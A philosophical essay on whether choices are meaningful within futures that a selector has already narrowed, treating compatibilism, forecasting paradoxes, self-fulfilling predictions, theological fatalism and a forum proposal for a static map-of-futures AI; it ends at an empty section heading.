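# Meaningful choice within a future that something else has already selected

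## What it means to select a future and to choose within it

Philosophers have long asked whether people can choose freely if something outside them settles what they will do. A narrower, related question arises if someone or something can survey every way the future could go and settle which of those ways can happen. People then deliberate, decide and act within the remaining futures much as they ordinarily do. Is it coherent to call their choices meaningful, and in what sense?

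The question is an old one in theology, where a creator picks a world while knowing what its inhabitants would do. It also arises in politics, because masters, officials and committee chairs often decide what other people may choose from. More recently, it has come up in writing about machines that might one day run the world and leave people room to decide. In all of these cases, it is easy to confuse things that a very small example can help distinguish.

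### Four histories and a selector

Ana lives in a town and must either stay or leave. Ben sees what she did and then decides whether to stay or leave himself. A complete history specifies everything that happens, including every choice anyone makes. This example includes only Ana's and Ben's choices, because nothing in it depends on anything else, so it has four complete histories. The selector is whoever or whatever determines which histories can happen. The feasible set consists of the histories that can still happen once the selector has acted.

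Someone who says that the future is "already selected" might have any of these situations in mind:

| What the selector does | Histories left | Ana can | Ben can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all four | Both stay; only Ben leaves; only Ana leaves; both leave | Stay or leave | Stay or leave, whatever Ana did |
| Closes "both leave" | Both stay; only Ben leaves; only Ana leaves | Stay or leave | Stay or leave if Ana stayed; only stay if she left |
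| Settles on "only Ana leaves" | Only Ana leaves | Only leave | Only stay |

A selector that only lists the histories rules none of them out, so it hardly counts as a selector. One proposed AI system, which would serve only as a map of possible futures, is of this kind.

Now suppose the selector rules out the history in which both leave, for example by sending a last bus with one free seat. Ana can take the seat, and if she does not, Ben can. Their decisions settle which of the three remaining histories comes about, which is choice within the set. Neither of them can add a second seat to the bus, so they have no influence over the set, meaning no power to change which histories are in it. If Ana leaves, Ben no longer can, but she has only brought about one of the three histories that were already in the set.

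Who gets to choose depends on which histories are left, not just how many. Closing any one of the four leaves Ana with both her options but removes Ben's choice in one of the two situations he might face. If two are closed and only "both stay" and "both leave" remain, Ana decides for both of them. If Ana stays in both of the remaining histories, only Ben has a choice.

### When one history remains

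If the selector picks the history in which Ana leaves and Ben stays, "choosing within it" can only mean that their choices are part of what makes that history happen. They can't pick among histories, because only one remains.

This is less than most people want from a choice, but Ana's deliberation can still affect whether she leaves, even if the outcome is settled. If she leaves because she decided to, her decision is among the causes of her leaving, and without it, other things being equal, she would have stayed. The eighteenth-century philosopher Holbach compared a person to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not. On that picture, Ana would leave whatever she decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers on both sides of the free will debate widely regard this as a mistake.

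Holbach's picture fits a different history, in which Ana decides to stay but somebody carries her to the bus. A selector could select that history too, and in it her decision would have no effect on whether she leaves. So it matters which history the selector picks, and in particular whether people's decisions affect what happens in it.

Another, much weaker reason for calling the future settled is that there is already a truth about what Ana will do. This truth closes no histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers almost universally agree that such truths are compatible with free will, since a statement can be true without being necessary. "Ana will leave" can be true while Ana is still able to stay.

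### Determinism, compatibilism and libertarianism

The case with one history resembles determinism, which is standardly defined as the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, entails a complete description of it at every other time. The philosopher Christian List states a version in terms of histories in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012). In his version, any two possible histories that are the same up to some time are the same throughout, so histories never branch. Ana's and Ben's four histories all begin in the same way, so List's condition fails while at least two of them remain and holds once only one does.

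Selecting a future resembles determinism, but determinism in the standard sense concerns laws of nature, and a selector might work by other means. A creator who knew what people would freely do might settle on one history without causing the choices in it, so that case needs separate treatment.

Compatibilism is the view that an action can be free even if earlier conditions determine it. Libertarians about free will hold that people have it and that earlier conditions cannot determine a free action. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a growing consensus that, in a deterministic universe, no one is ever able to do anything other than what they actually do. This is consistent with the survey because many compatibilists no longer think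 that freedom, or at least the freedom that moral responsibility requires, includes the ability to do otherwise.

The best-known argument against that ability is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, state it using an operator N, where "N*p*" means that *p* is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. The argument uses Rule Alpha, which allows the step from "necessarily *p*" to N*p*, and Rule Beta, which allows the step from N*p* and N(if *p*, then *q*) to N*q*. Let P be the entire state of the world before humans existed, L the laws of nature, and Q "Ana leaves".

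1. Necessarily, if P and L, then Q. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P, then (if L, then Q). (The same claim, rearranged.)
3. N(if P, then (if L, then Q)). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. NP. (No one has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L, then Q). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. NL. (No one has a choice about the laws.)
7. NQ. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

So no one, including Ana, has any choice about whether Ana leaves.

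Some compatibilists reject step 4. They say that Ana could have stayed, and that the past would have been different if she had. Others reject step 6 and say the same about the laws. Neither group thinks that Ana can change the past or break a law of nature, but Cyr and Gilley point out that many philosophers find both replies hard to accept. A counterexample to Rule Beta also led van Inwagen to revise the argument.

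The same reasoning applies to a selector if N is read as covering only the people in the town, since the selector presumably did have a choice about its own act, S. If S guarantees that Ana leaves, and nobody in the town has or ever had a choice about S, then nobody in the town has a choice about whether she leaves. Influence over the set would make a difference here, because if Ana could have swayed the selector, then NS is false and the argument fails.

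### Alternatives at the level of agents

List wants to keep both determinism and the ability to do otherwise. He proposes three conditions which, perhaps with some fine-tuning, he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will:

- Intentional agency: the person acts in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that the person could take.
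- Causal control: the person's beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of the action. Without the intention to leave, Ana would not leave; with that intention, in similar circumstances, she would.

Ana can satisfy the conditions of agency and control in the history that the selector chose. The condition of having alternatives is harder to satisfy, and some philosophers would drop it. Daniel Dennett cites Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and supposedly said that he could do no other. Dennett counts this as a free act without an alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

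List argues that a deterministic world can contain alternatives because it can be described at two levels. Physics describes the world in full microscopic detail, while psychology and decision theory describe people and their surroundings much more coarsely. The physical state of the world determines Ana's psychological state, but many different physical states would give her the same psychological one. Suppose that two arrangements of particles, *p*₁ and *p*₂, both amount to "Ana sits at her kitchen table, undecided". The laws of physics lead from *p*₁ to her leaving and from *p*₂ to her staying. Neither physical history branches, but at the coarser level both start from the same state, which therefore has two possible continuations. List concludes that both leaving and staying are possible for her.

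List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, argues that this level of description is the one that counts because we cannot explain human behaviour without treating people as agents, and treating them as agents presupposes that they have options. We believe in electrons because our best physics depends on them, and he thinks we should believe in people's options on the same grounds.

Cyr and Gilley think this does not remove the threat. The particles in Ana's kitchen are arranged as *p*₁, and that arrangement and the laws together entail that she leaves. Another arrangement would have given her the same state of mind and led her to stay, but it was not the actual one. The fork may reflect only what psychology cannot predict. *No Easy Compatibilism* compares her position to a video game in which two next moves seem open to the player but the code already determines one of them. A player who found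 this out would be right to conclude that she had no genuine alternative. Cyr and Gilley argue that List can give Ana one only by letting either the past or the laws vary, and that he then faces the same difficulties as traditional compatibilists.

I think this is right about what List has to concede, though he concedes it more openly than his critics acknowledge.

In his 2012 paper, List discusses the sentence "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar". He argues that it ordinarily means Brutus could have done so "in view of his capacities as an agent", not "in view of the full physical history of the world". He therefore holds less than the whole past fixed. It is still disputed whether our ordinary and scientific talk about what people can do is enough to justify this choice.

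Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that List's two-level model works formally but doubts that it captures the kind of control that would make blame fair. A theory can explain behaviour well without capturing that control, which he thinks was the traditional worry all along. Compatibilism does not depend on List's model, however. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, defends compatibilism by appealing to how "possible" shifts with context, while calling List's agent-level version questionable.

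List concedes that determinism at the psychological level would undermine free will in his sense, and for Ana and Ben this matters more than any of these objections. The four histories describe them at that level, in terms of seeing, deciding, staying and leaving. If only one of the four is feasible, Ana and Ben have no alternatives at that level, whatever the physics is like.

List's view might still help if the selector picked only the starting arrangement *p*₁ and everything after it followed from deterministic laws. The laws also permit *p*₂, so List could still count staying as possible for Ana. But the selector's act excluded every history that runs through *p*₂ from the feasible set. Whether Ana had an alternative then depends on whether we should hold that act fixed, and it seems we should if she had no say in it.

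### Four questions for every case

Timpe's *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* distinguishes approaches that require a free person to be able to do otherwise from approaches that focus on whether the action originates in the person. List and Rabinowicz (2014), in *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, observe that free will is widely thought to require both the possibility of acting otherwise and choices that the person endorses. Both ideas concern Ana's relation to her own action. Her relation to the selector raises two more questions, so there are four to ask about every case.

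1. Are there real alternatives? When the bus has one free seat, Ana has them, and Ben has them only if she stays.
2. Is the person the source of the choice? Ana may be the source of her leaving even if no other history is feasible, provided that she leaves for her own reasons and nobody carries her to the bus. Libertarians will add that nothing earlier may determine her decision.
3. Can the person affect which futures are feasible? If the town votes on how large a bus to send, Ana has some influence over the set. She may have it even if the vote goes against her and leaves her with fewer options than a generous selector would have done.
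4. Does anyone hold unchecked power over the person? A selector might leave all four histories open today and be able to close any of them tomorrow, for no reason and without answering to anyone. On the view of freedom as non-domination, that power already makes Ana less free, whether or not the selector ever uses it.

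## A map of all possible futures that people can consult

The weakest selector in the table above lists Ana's and Ben's four histories and rules out none of them. In 2025 the pseudonymous author ank proposed building something similar on a vast scale, in posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites for discussing AI and ethics. *All of ank's Comments + Replies* describes an artificial intelligence that would be "a giant place" in which humans were the only agents. People would walk around in it, see the consequences of every choice open to them and take whatever they wanted.

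### A place instead of an agent

The posts compare a chatbot to a librarian who reads out short quotations but lets nobody into the library. In this comparison, an AI agent is worse because it leaves the library and starts rearranging the readers' homes. ank wants to let people explore the model itself, perhaps as a computer game set on a copy of the Earth.

It isn't obvious how a static thing could contain events. Milan W, a reader on LessWrong, asked what use a garden would be if every blade of grass were rigid and the water did not flow. The answer was that each moment of the world's history is a three-dimensional shape, and these shapes can be stacked like the frames of a film. Nothing in the stack moves, but it records every movement, and a visitor who attends to one shape after another experiences time passing. Each stack is a complete history, and the place would hold a huge number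 of them.

*Artificial Static Place Intelligence*, one of ank's shorter posts, explains why a place would be safer than an agent. Nobody can foresee the long-term consequences of an action, so even a well-meaning superintelligent agent would make mistakes. It might save a dying man who turned out to be the next Hitler. People make mistakes too, but each person's mistakes are slow and small relative to the population, while a single mistake by a superintelligence could be instant and catastrophic. A static place takes no actions, so it makes no mistakes of this kind.

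This argument also counts against the place. If nobody can see the long-term consequences of saving the dying man, nobody can build a map that shows them. The author accepts that an exact simulation of the world would run no faster than the world does, and that a faster one would have to be simpler and might be wrong. People would still have time to check the map, since an error in it does no damage until someone acts on it, but that is much less than seeing the consequences of every possible choice.

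### Undoing, voting and counting

The posts attach to the map a political programme whose main principle is reversibility. Nobody should be stuck for good in a future they regret, so anyone who enters a grim world must be able to leave it at once. The author distrusts permanent rules for the same reason, since each one removes all the futures in which it is broken.

Voting would be a check on whatever AI people live with. On ank's "AI Election Day", held at least once a year, everyone would vote on how to change the AI and make sure they could still switch it off and manage without it. In one version, every citizen has a button, and if more than half of the voters press it, the system stops until people reconfigure it.

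ank also wants to measure progress by the "sum of freedoms", which is roughly the number of futures that each person could bring about, added up over everyone. ank suggests money, power and the speed at which someone can change the world as rough stand-ins for it. The human total should keep growing, and faster than the total for AI systems.

The power to undo things adds histories to the feasible set, which is what the author wants. If Ana leaves town and comes back a year later, she brings about a new history in which she was away for a year, rather than restoring the one in which she stayed. But a guarantee that people can *always* undo things also removes histories, so somebody who guaranteed this for everyone would be selecting futures. Ana could no longer make Ben a promise that she would be unable to take back, and every history in which somebody binds themselves for good would be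 ruled out. The author allows adults to choose to die, but people often want to bind themselves in smaller matters.

Counting futures has its own difficulties. The bus with one free seat leaves three histories. If whoever gets the seat can also pick a red or a blue ticket, there are five: both stay, Ben leaves with either ticket, or Ana leaves with either ticket. That is more than the original four, yet Ana and Ben still can't both leave, and they have gained only a choice of colour. A total also doesn't show who has the futures. It can rise because one rich resident gains many options while everybody else loses a few. The author hopes that people will become more equal, but this is a separate aim that the sum does not measure.

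Milan W raised a related doubt in the comments, suggesting that ank was conflating capability with freedom. Capability can increase without freedom increasing. For example, a servant who learns to read can do more than before but still has the same master.

Other readers objected on different grounds. Seth Herd, discussing an earlier version of the idea, argued that developers will build AI that follows instructions unless opinion or theory shifts dramatically, and that proposals should start from what people are building. Garrett Baker doubted the quality of arguments that took an hour to read and that the author could not break into smaller pieces. A reader whom ank addresses as Vladimir thought the posts communicated nothing new or plausible in a legible way. These are reasonable complaints about a set of forum posts that contain no working system, but they don't address whether such a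 map, if built, would leave people's choices alone.

A reader whom ank calls daijin asked why anyone needed a simulated Earth when a plain chat window would do. Daijin guessed that most people don't consult the source material in libraries because it is dense and takes effort to use. Daijin suggested breaking texts into small statements, each with the conditions under which it holds, and having a program retrieve the relevant ones. Ank replied that the motive was safety: a static model is as harmless as a statue unless people make it harmful, and everyone should be able to look inside it, not only researchers. But opening the model to everyone doesn't make anything in it easier to find, and daijin's program would have to choose which statements to retrieve, as a librarian would.

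### Why the map needs a filter

Suppose 33 people live in Ana's town, each of them either stays or leaves, and the bus has room for everyone. There are 2³³, or 8,589,934,592, possible histories. Someone who looked at one every second without stopping would need about 272 years to see them all. A thirty-fourth resident would double the number. A map of real lives would be larger still, because people make more than one choice and most choices have more than two options.

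So people will consult only the parts of the map that an interface selects, and somebody has to decide how it selects them.

Random sampling can mislead the town's residents, even though it may look neutral because it gives every history the same chance of appearing. In most of these histories, about half the town leaves, because there are more ways to choose 16 people out of 33 than to choose two. Five people or fewer leave in only about one history in 30,000. If hardly anybody wants to go, a random sample will almost never show residents anything like what they are likely to do.

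Residents could also filter the list themselves by asking questions. If Ana asks only for histories in which Ben stays, she removes half of the list and has 4,294,967,296 left. After 30 such questions about different people, she would have eight left, which she could read. This partly solves the problem, because each person can search for what matters to them. But Ana has to think of the questions, and if the interface suggests some, the designer's view of what matters again influences which histories she reads.

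The remaining option is to rank the histories by how likely or how good they are. The author suggests that visitors could filter the worlds or take a random good one, but choosing a good one requires a standard for "good". Even ten histories can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

Whether the filter's designer selects futures depends on how people use the map. If they use it as a guide to the world they already live in, the filter rules out no futures. The history in which only the baker leaves may never appear on any screen, but the baker can still leave, and all 8.6 billion histories remain in the feasible set. The designer does affect which histories people think of, and therefore which one they bring about. The claim that a map selects nothing is true here only in a narrow sense, and it should not reassure anyone who cares about where the town ends up.

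The author also wants people to *enter* the worlds on the map and live in them, which they could do only through the interface. Nobody could enter a world that the filter never shows, so the filter's designer would decide which worlds people can live in. The proposal already involves some selection, since the author would allow every configuration of the world except permanently dystopian ones, in which a single dictator or AI has enslaved everyone else. Few people would object to this exclusion, but someone has to decide which worlds it covers.

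In both uses, the designer has power over residents even if the present ranking is fair, because the designer could change it at any time. The author's remedy would be a vote, which would help. If residents can vote to replace the filter, they can check the designer's power, and where they can reach the map only through the filter, they also gain influence over the set. But they could not vote on every possible ranking, so somebody would have to draw up a shortlist, as a committee chair does.

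### The people in the picture

In one of the histories on the map, Ana sits at her kitchen table, thinks about the job in the city and the friends she would miss, and decides to leave. Does the Ana in that history choose anything?

If the history is only a record, Ana doesn't meet List's condition of causal control, which requires that a person's intention make a difference to what she does. The record describes her decision as causing her to act, but nothing in the record causes anything else in it. If somebody erased the frame in which she forms her intention, the frame in which she boards the bus would stay the same.

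To record what Ana would do, though, the builders might have to simulate her in great detail, and a detailed enough simulation might itself deliberate. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could do this. If it could, then somebody made a choice while the program was running, and the builders created that person to see what she would do.

The posts are inconsistent about whether the people on the map can feel. *Artificial Static Place Intelligence* takes it as an axiom that every agent in the multiverse feels real pain and pleasure. Elsewhere the author says that static shapes can't feel pain, and gives this as a reason to think the place is safe. If the people on the map can feel, a map of all possible futures contains every possible atrocity, with real victims. If they can't, someone who moves into one of its worlds will meet nobody there except other visitors. The author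 mostly seems to assume the second, since visitors are supposed to find real volunteers to join them.

Whether a visitor keeps making choices after entering depends on how the place works. Suppose Ana picks the history in which only she leaves, forgets that she picked it, and lives through it frame by frame. She has made one choice, at the entrance, and everything afterwards follows the record, including what feel like decisions. But if she can depart from the record, and the place then moves her to another history that matches her life up to that moment, she goes on choosing for as long as she is there.

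This second arrangement gets complicated when Ben visits too. If Ana and Ben are both in the history in which only she leaves, and he decides to follow her, they both end up in the history in which both leave, even if Ana doesn't want that. She can keep her preferred history only if the Ben in it becomes a picture. A place with real companions therefore has the same conflicts as a town and can't give everyone the future they would have picked.

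### A forecast that its subject can read

A map that contains all four of Ana and Ben's possible histories stays correct whatever they do, even if they look at it first. If the designer ranks the histories by likelihood and people read the top one as what *will* happen, the map becomes a forecast. That forecast can be wrong, for instance because the person it concerns reads it and then acts differently.

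Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability. Imagine a box with a lamp and two buttons, "on" and "off", for entering a prediction of whether the lamp will be on at noon. The box is wired so that pressing "on" keeps the lamp off and pressing "off" turns it on. Such a box would be easy to build. Now suppose that the laws of nature are deterministic and that a machine has a complete description of those laws and of the present state of the world. It seems the machine must be able to calculate whether the lamp will be on. But if it has to press the button that matches its prediction, the prediction will be false.

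Ben can behave like the box. Suppose that a forecaster has to tell him "you will leave" or "you will stay", and that he always does the opposite. Write *f*(*a*) for what he does after hearing announcement *a*. A correct announcement is one for which *f*(*a*) = *a*. Since *f*("leave") is staying and *f*("stay") is leaving, there isn't one. With two announcements and two possible actions, there are four ways in which Ben might respond:

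| Ben's disposition | Told "you will leave" | Told "you will stay" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | Stays | Leaves | None |
| Set on leaving | Leaves | Leaves | "You will leave" |
| Set on staying | Stays | Stays | "You will stay" |
| Suggestible | Leaves | Stays | Both |

The forecaster may still know exactly what the contrarian Ben will do. She can tell him that he will leave, write "Ben will stay" on a piece of paper, seal it in an envelope and be right. What she can't do is tell *him* the truth in this form. (If she only ever used envelopes, the remaining issue would be whether foreknowledge by itself removes freedom, which is a different and much older argument.)

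She can also tell him, "If I say that you will leave, you will stay, and if I say that you will stay, you will leave." This conditional is true, and Ben can't defy it because it leaves open which he will do. It is a small part of a map of possible futures. An honest guide for people who react to what they read would consist largely of such statements and leave the choice to them.

Ben's habit of defying predictions makes him easy to steer, though he might think it protects him from the forecaster. If she wants him to stay and doesn't mind being wrong, she only has to tell him that he will leave. So someone can select what a contrarian does by announcing a false forecast, and what a suggestible person does by announcing a true one. The announcement makes no difference to what Ben does only when he is set on leaving or set on staying.

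### Predictors inside and outside the world

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers (2010) use the paradox to separate two kinds of predictor that people often treat as one. An external predictor is outside the universe and only observes it. If determinism is true, it could in principle work out everything that will happen. An embedded predictor is part of the universe and can interact with the things it predicts, and determinism does not imply that it could do the same. Rummens and Cuypers stress that this limit does not come from missing information or slow computers, so even a machine with perfect information would fail with the box.

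When people consult the giant place, as they are supposed to, what it shows them becomes one of the causes of what they do. That makes it embedded, even if it is static. In one of the comments, ank describes it as isolated from our world, which makes it sound like an external predictor, and it would be close to one if nobody ever looked at it.

Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) explains why this is no threat to determinism. The title refers to Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the entire future. Determinism connects the state of the whole world at one time with its state at other times. It doesn't imply that one part of the world can find out and announce what another part will do, since the announcement is itself an event in the world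 and may affect the behavior it predicts.

Suppose that, in the box case, the laws and the starting state entail that the machine presses "on". Then they also entail that the lamp is off at noon. Someone outside the universe could read off both facts without contradiction. The machine can't use the second fact, because entering it would mean pressing "off", and it presses "off" only in some other history, where the lamp comes on.

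Syrakos objects that the paradox shows nothing about determinism, and the structure of the example supports him. The paradox needs only a rule that pairs each announcement with the opposite outcome, so the lack of a correct announcement is no evidence for or against determinism. The announcement would still be false in a world where some events are random, as long as the box's wiring works. And in a deterministic world without such a box, nothing in the paradox rules out a machine that predicts what happens.

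This fits with Rummens and Cuypers's view of external predictors, since they agree that determinism would leave those predictors unaffected. The disagreement is more about the paradox's subject, which seems better described as announcements and the things that respond to them.

The paradox doesn't show that Ben is free either. He can make any prediction false, but the lamp does so just as reliably, and nobody thinks the lamp has free will. Someone who already believed that Ben could not do otherwise has no reason to change their mind after hearing about the paradox.

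### Forecasts that come true because people react to them

Many public forecasts about large groups can be correct even if people react against them, although Ben's case suggests otherwise. Two papers showed this in 1954. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, asked whether a pollster could publish a forecast that would still be right after voters responded to it by joining the expected winner or rallying to the expected loser. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked the same about social forecasts such as those of prices. All three concluded that a correct public forecast is possible in principle if people's reactions meet certain conditions.

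A small example shows how this works. Suppose that people are less inclined to vote when they expect a high turnout, because they think that their own vote will matter less. If the published forecast is *p*, the actual turnout is

*T*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*.

A pollster who publishes 0.6 gets a turnout of 0.5. If she had published 0.5 instead, the turnout would have been 0.55. In both cases voters have made her forecast wrong. But she can look for a forecast that allows for their reaction, which means one where *T*(*p*) = *p*:

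0.8 − 0.5*p* = *p*, so 1.5*p* = 0.8 and *p* ≈ 0.533.

If she publishes 0.533, people read it, some of them decide not to bother, and 53.3% turn out.

She could also find this number by trial and error, as long as she does it on paper before publishing anything. Starting from 0.6, the formula gives 0.5, then 0.55, 0.525, 0.5375 and 0.53125. Each result is on the other side of 0.533 from the one before and half as far away.

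A solution exists because turnout changes smoothly with the forecast, not because of these particular numbers. If the pollster publishes 0, turnout is 0.8, which is above the forecast. If she publishes 1, turnout is 0.3, which is below it. Somewhere between 0 and 1, the forecast and turnout must therefore be equal. Simon relied on a general version of this reasoning, a fixed-point theorem, as did Grunberg and Modigliani. It requires that a small change in the forecast produce only a small change in the result. Ben breaks this condition because he has only two actions and jumps from one to the other. A large electorate can satisfy it almost exactly even if every voter switches as abruptly as Ben, as long as they don't all switch at the same forecast.

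In a small town, there may be no correct number for the pollster to announce. With 33 residents, the number of voters is 26.4 minus half the number announced, rounded to the nearest whole number. If she announces 17, the result is 17.9, so 18 people vote. If she announces 18, the result is 17.4, so 17 people vote. No other number works either. The town as a whole is a mild contrarian, because its turnout always differs from the announcement by at least one person. In a town of any size, the pollster also has to know how people will react, and in practice she isn't given the formula.

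In the turnout example only one forecast comes true, so a pollster who wants to be right has no choice about what to publish. This changes if people like to do what others do. Suppose that the town is planning a meeting and nobody wants to sit in an empty hall. If the forecast is 30% attendance or less, only 10% come. If it is 70% or more, 90% come. Between those points attendance rises steadily, by two percentage points for each point in the forecast. Three forecasts are now correct:

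- 10%, which keeps almost everybody at home.
- 50%, which brings exactly half the town. This one is fragile, since a forecast of 51% would bring 52%.
- 90%, which fills the hall.

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of these forecasts to another, because whichever she publishes will turn out to be right. But if the residents respond as described, she selects how full the hall will be by announcing it, and so settles whether the meeting succeeds. She does this without compelling anyone. Each resident decides for an ordinary reason, which is how many others they expect to see there, and each could have done otherwise.

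The designer who ranks the map's 8.6 billion histories by likelihood may well be in the same position. The designer has to take into account that people will see the ranking, and several different rankings may each prove accurate once published. The record of correct predictions would look the same whichever one the designer published, so checking the forecasts against events would not reveal that anyone had made a choice. To see that there had been a choice, residents would have to know about the unpublished rankings. They could then vote on which of the accurate rankings to publish without making the forecast any less accurate.

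## An infallible forecaster who does not interfere

A forecaster who seals her prediction in an envelope and shows it to nobody has no effect on what Ben does. Ben habitually defies announced predictions, but that doesn't hinder her because he never hears hers. An old argument concludes that Ben is still unfree if the forecaster could not have been wrong.

Philosophers call this conclusion theological fatalism, because the forecaster they usually have in mind is God. Hunt (1998), in *What Is the Problem of Theological Fatalism?*, finds the first clear version of the argument in Augustine and separates two problems it raises. One is a problem only for people who believe in both an all-knowing God and libertarian free will. The other is a problem for everyone. The argument appears to show that an action could fail to be free just because a third party has a belief about it, which seems incredible.

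### The telephone argument

Suppose that Ana's telephone will ring at nine tomorrow morning and that she will answer it. Let T be the statement "Ana will answer the telephone at nine tomorrow". The version of the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004) uses the term "now-necessary" for things that nobody can do anything about any longer, such as milk that somebody has already spilled. With a forecaster in place of God, it has ten steps:

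1. Yesterday the forecaster infallibly believed T. (Assumption.)
2. If something happened in the past, it is now-necessary that it happened. (The necessity of the past.)
3. It is now-necessary that the forecaster believed T yesterday. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Necessarily, if the forecaster believed T yesterday, then T. (This is what "infallibly" means.)
5. If *p* is now-necessary, and necessarily *q* is true if *p* is, then *q* is now-necessary. (The transfer of necessity.)
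6. It is now-necessary that T. (From 3, 4 and 5.)
7. If it is now-necessary that T, Ana cannot do otherwise than answer.
8. Ana cannot do otherwise than answer. (From 6 and 7.)
9. If a person cannot do otherwise, she does not act freely.
10. Ana will not answer freely. (From 8 and 9.)

This argument looks much like van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, with yesterday's belief in place of the distant past and the laws of nature. But it doesn't imply that anything causes Ana to answer. Hunt points out that the necessity of the past is different from causal necessity and in one way stronger. An all-powerful being could presumably suspend a law of nature to prevent an event, but even such a being could not undo yesterday's events.

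Philosophers widely agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep both the infallible forecaster and Ana's freedom has to reject step 1, 2, 5 or 9. Few reject step 5. Rule Beta plays the same part in van Inwagen's argument, but the counterexample to it does not affect step 5, which requires a strictly necessary link between *p* and *q*. Fabio Lampert questioned step 5 in 2025, arguing that the same principle would let God's knowledge of quite different truths produce fatalism too. Some philosophers reject step 9 because they deny that freedom needs alternatives, an idea best tested on cases where a controller ensures one result. Compatibilists who think that Ana could do otherwise even if earlier causes determined her action will probably not worry about step 8, so the argument is mainly a challenge to libertarians.

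### Why the forecaster has to be infallible

Ana always answers the telephone, so Ben may know that she will answer this time. He has good evidence and turns out to be right, so he has foreknowledge in the everyday sense. But Ana could have let the telephone ring, and then he would have been mistaken. Step 4 is therefore false of Ben's belief, and the argument does not apply to it.

An infallible forecaster cannot be wrong about anything she believes. A perfect record does not make a forecaster infallible, because one who has been right a thousand times out of a thousand may be wrong next time, and even one who never makes a mistake could have made one.

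Suppose the forecaster writes her belief on a note, and the histories include what she writes. There are then four histories, since she may write that Ana will answer or that Ana won't, and in either case Ana may answer or not.

| Forecaster | Stage | Histories that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The note says "she will answer" | Ana answers; Ana lets it ring |
| Infallible | Nothing on the note yet | The note says "she will answer" and she does; the note says "she won't" and she doesn't |
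| Infallible | The note says "she will answer" | Ana answers |

Infallibility rules out the two histories in which the note and Ana's action disagree, but she still has both options. She also has both if the note is fixed but the forecaster is merely reliable. Her options are reduced to one only when the forecaster is infallible and the past, including the note, is fixed.

In *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism*, Zagzebski (2025) imagines a being who has always been correct without being infallible and who then becomes infallible. It would be strange if this change suddenly made all future events necessary. We normally think that people know things because they are true, so improving someone's knowledge should not change the things she knows about.

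### If nothing is true yet about the telephone

One can reject step 1 by arguing that there is nothing yet for the forecaster to be right about. If Ana's choice is still open, neither "Ana will answer" nor "Ana won't answer" is true yet. This is the metaphysical sense of an open future. Aristotle seems to have held this view about whether there would be a sea battle the next day, and A. N. Prior used it against theological fatalism in 1962.

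Its defenders disagree about what to say instead. Some hold that "Ana will answer" is neither true nor false today. Patrick Todd, in his 2021 book *The Open Future*, argues that it is false, and that "Ana will let it ring" is false too. Both can be false, on his view, because the only facts about the future are those that the present and the laws of nature produce, and these don't yet produce either outcome. It is true only that she may do one or the other.

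Both versions fit awkwardly with how people talk. If Ben says on Monday that Ana will answer on Tuesday, and she does, most people would say that he was right on Monday. The past also poses a difficulty. Many philosophers who favour an open future think that only the present exists, so nothing in the future exists to make a statement true. But on their view the past doesn't exist either, and they still want there to be truths about it. Todd avoids this difficulty by relying on an intuition about the future alone. A 2025 symposium on his book included criticisms by Anthony Bigg and Kristie Miller, Mitchell Green, John MacFarlane and Ryan Wasserman, and Todd's response.

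Even if Todd is right about truth, a small change can save the telephone argument. The change is to define an infallible forecaster as one who cannot believe anything that is false or that *becomes* false. Step 4 is then the claim that, necessarily, if she believed T yesterday, T will become true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rest of the argument still works with matching changes.

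A defender of the open future can reply that the forecaster has no beliefs about matters that are still open. This is consistent, and the forecaster could still know everything there is to know. But then she has no belief about whether Ana will answer, and her note is blank. The reply protects Ana's freedom by denying that an infallible forecast of her choice could exist, so it doesn't settle whether such a forecast would take that freedom away.

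### A forecaster outside time

Boethius, writing in the sixth century, thought that God is outside time and grasps the whole of history in a single act that has no date. Aquinas compared this to the centre of a circle, which stands in the same relation to every point on the circumference. If the forecaster is also outside time, step 1 is false, because no infallible belief about Ana lies in the past.

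Zagzebski doubts that placing the forecaster outside time helps, because Ana can no more affect a timeless realm than she can affect the past. If she can do nothing about what the forecaster timelessly knows, a parallel argument concludes that she cannot do otherwise. Its premise about timeless knowledge is weaker than the one about the past, since everyone has firm intuitions about the past but hardly anyone has any about timelessness. Katherin Rogers argues that eternity is more like the present, which is not fixed in the way the past is.

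The envelope raises a more serious difficulty, because a forecaster's timelessness could protect Ana's choice only if the forecaster never wrote anything down. Peter van Inwagen imagines that a timeless God causes a stone slab to exist, with an inscription saying that van Inwagen will answer the telephone on a certain morning in 2034. The slab is in time, so once it exists, it is part of the past, and it cannot be wrong. The same is true of the note about Ana.

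### Beliefs that depend on what Ana does

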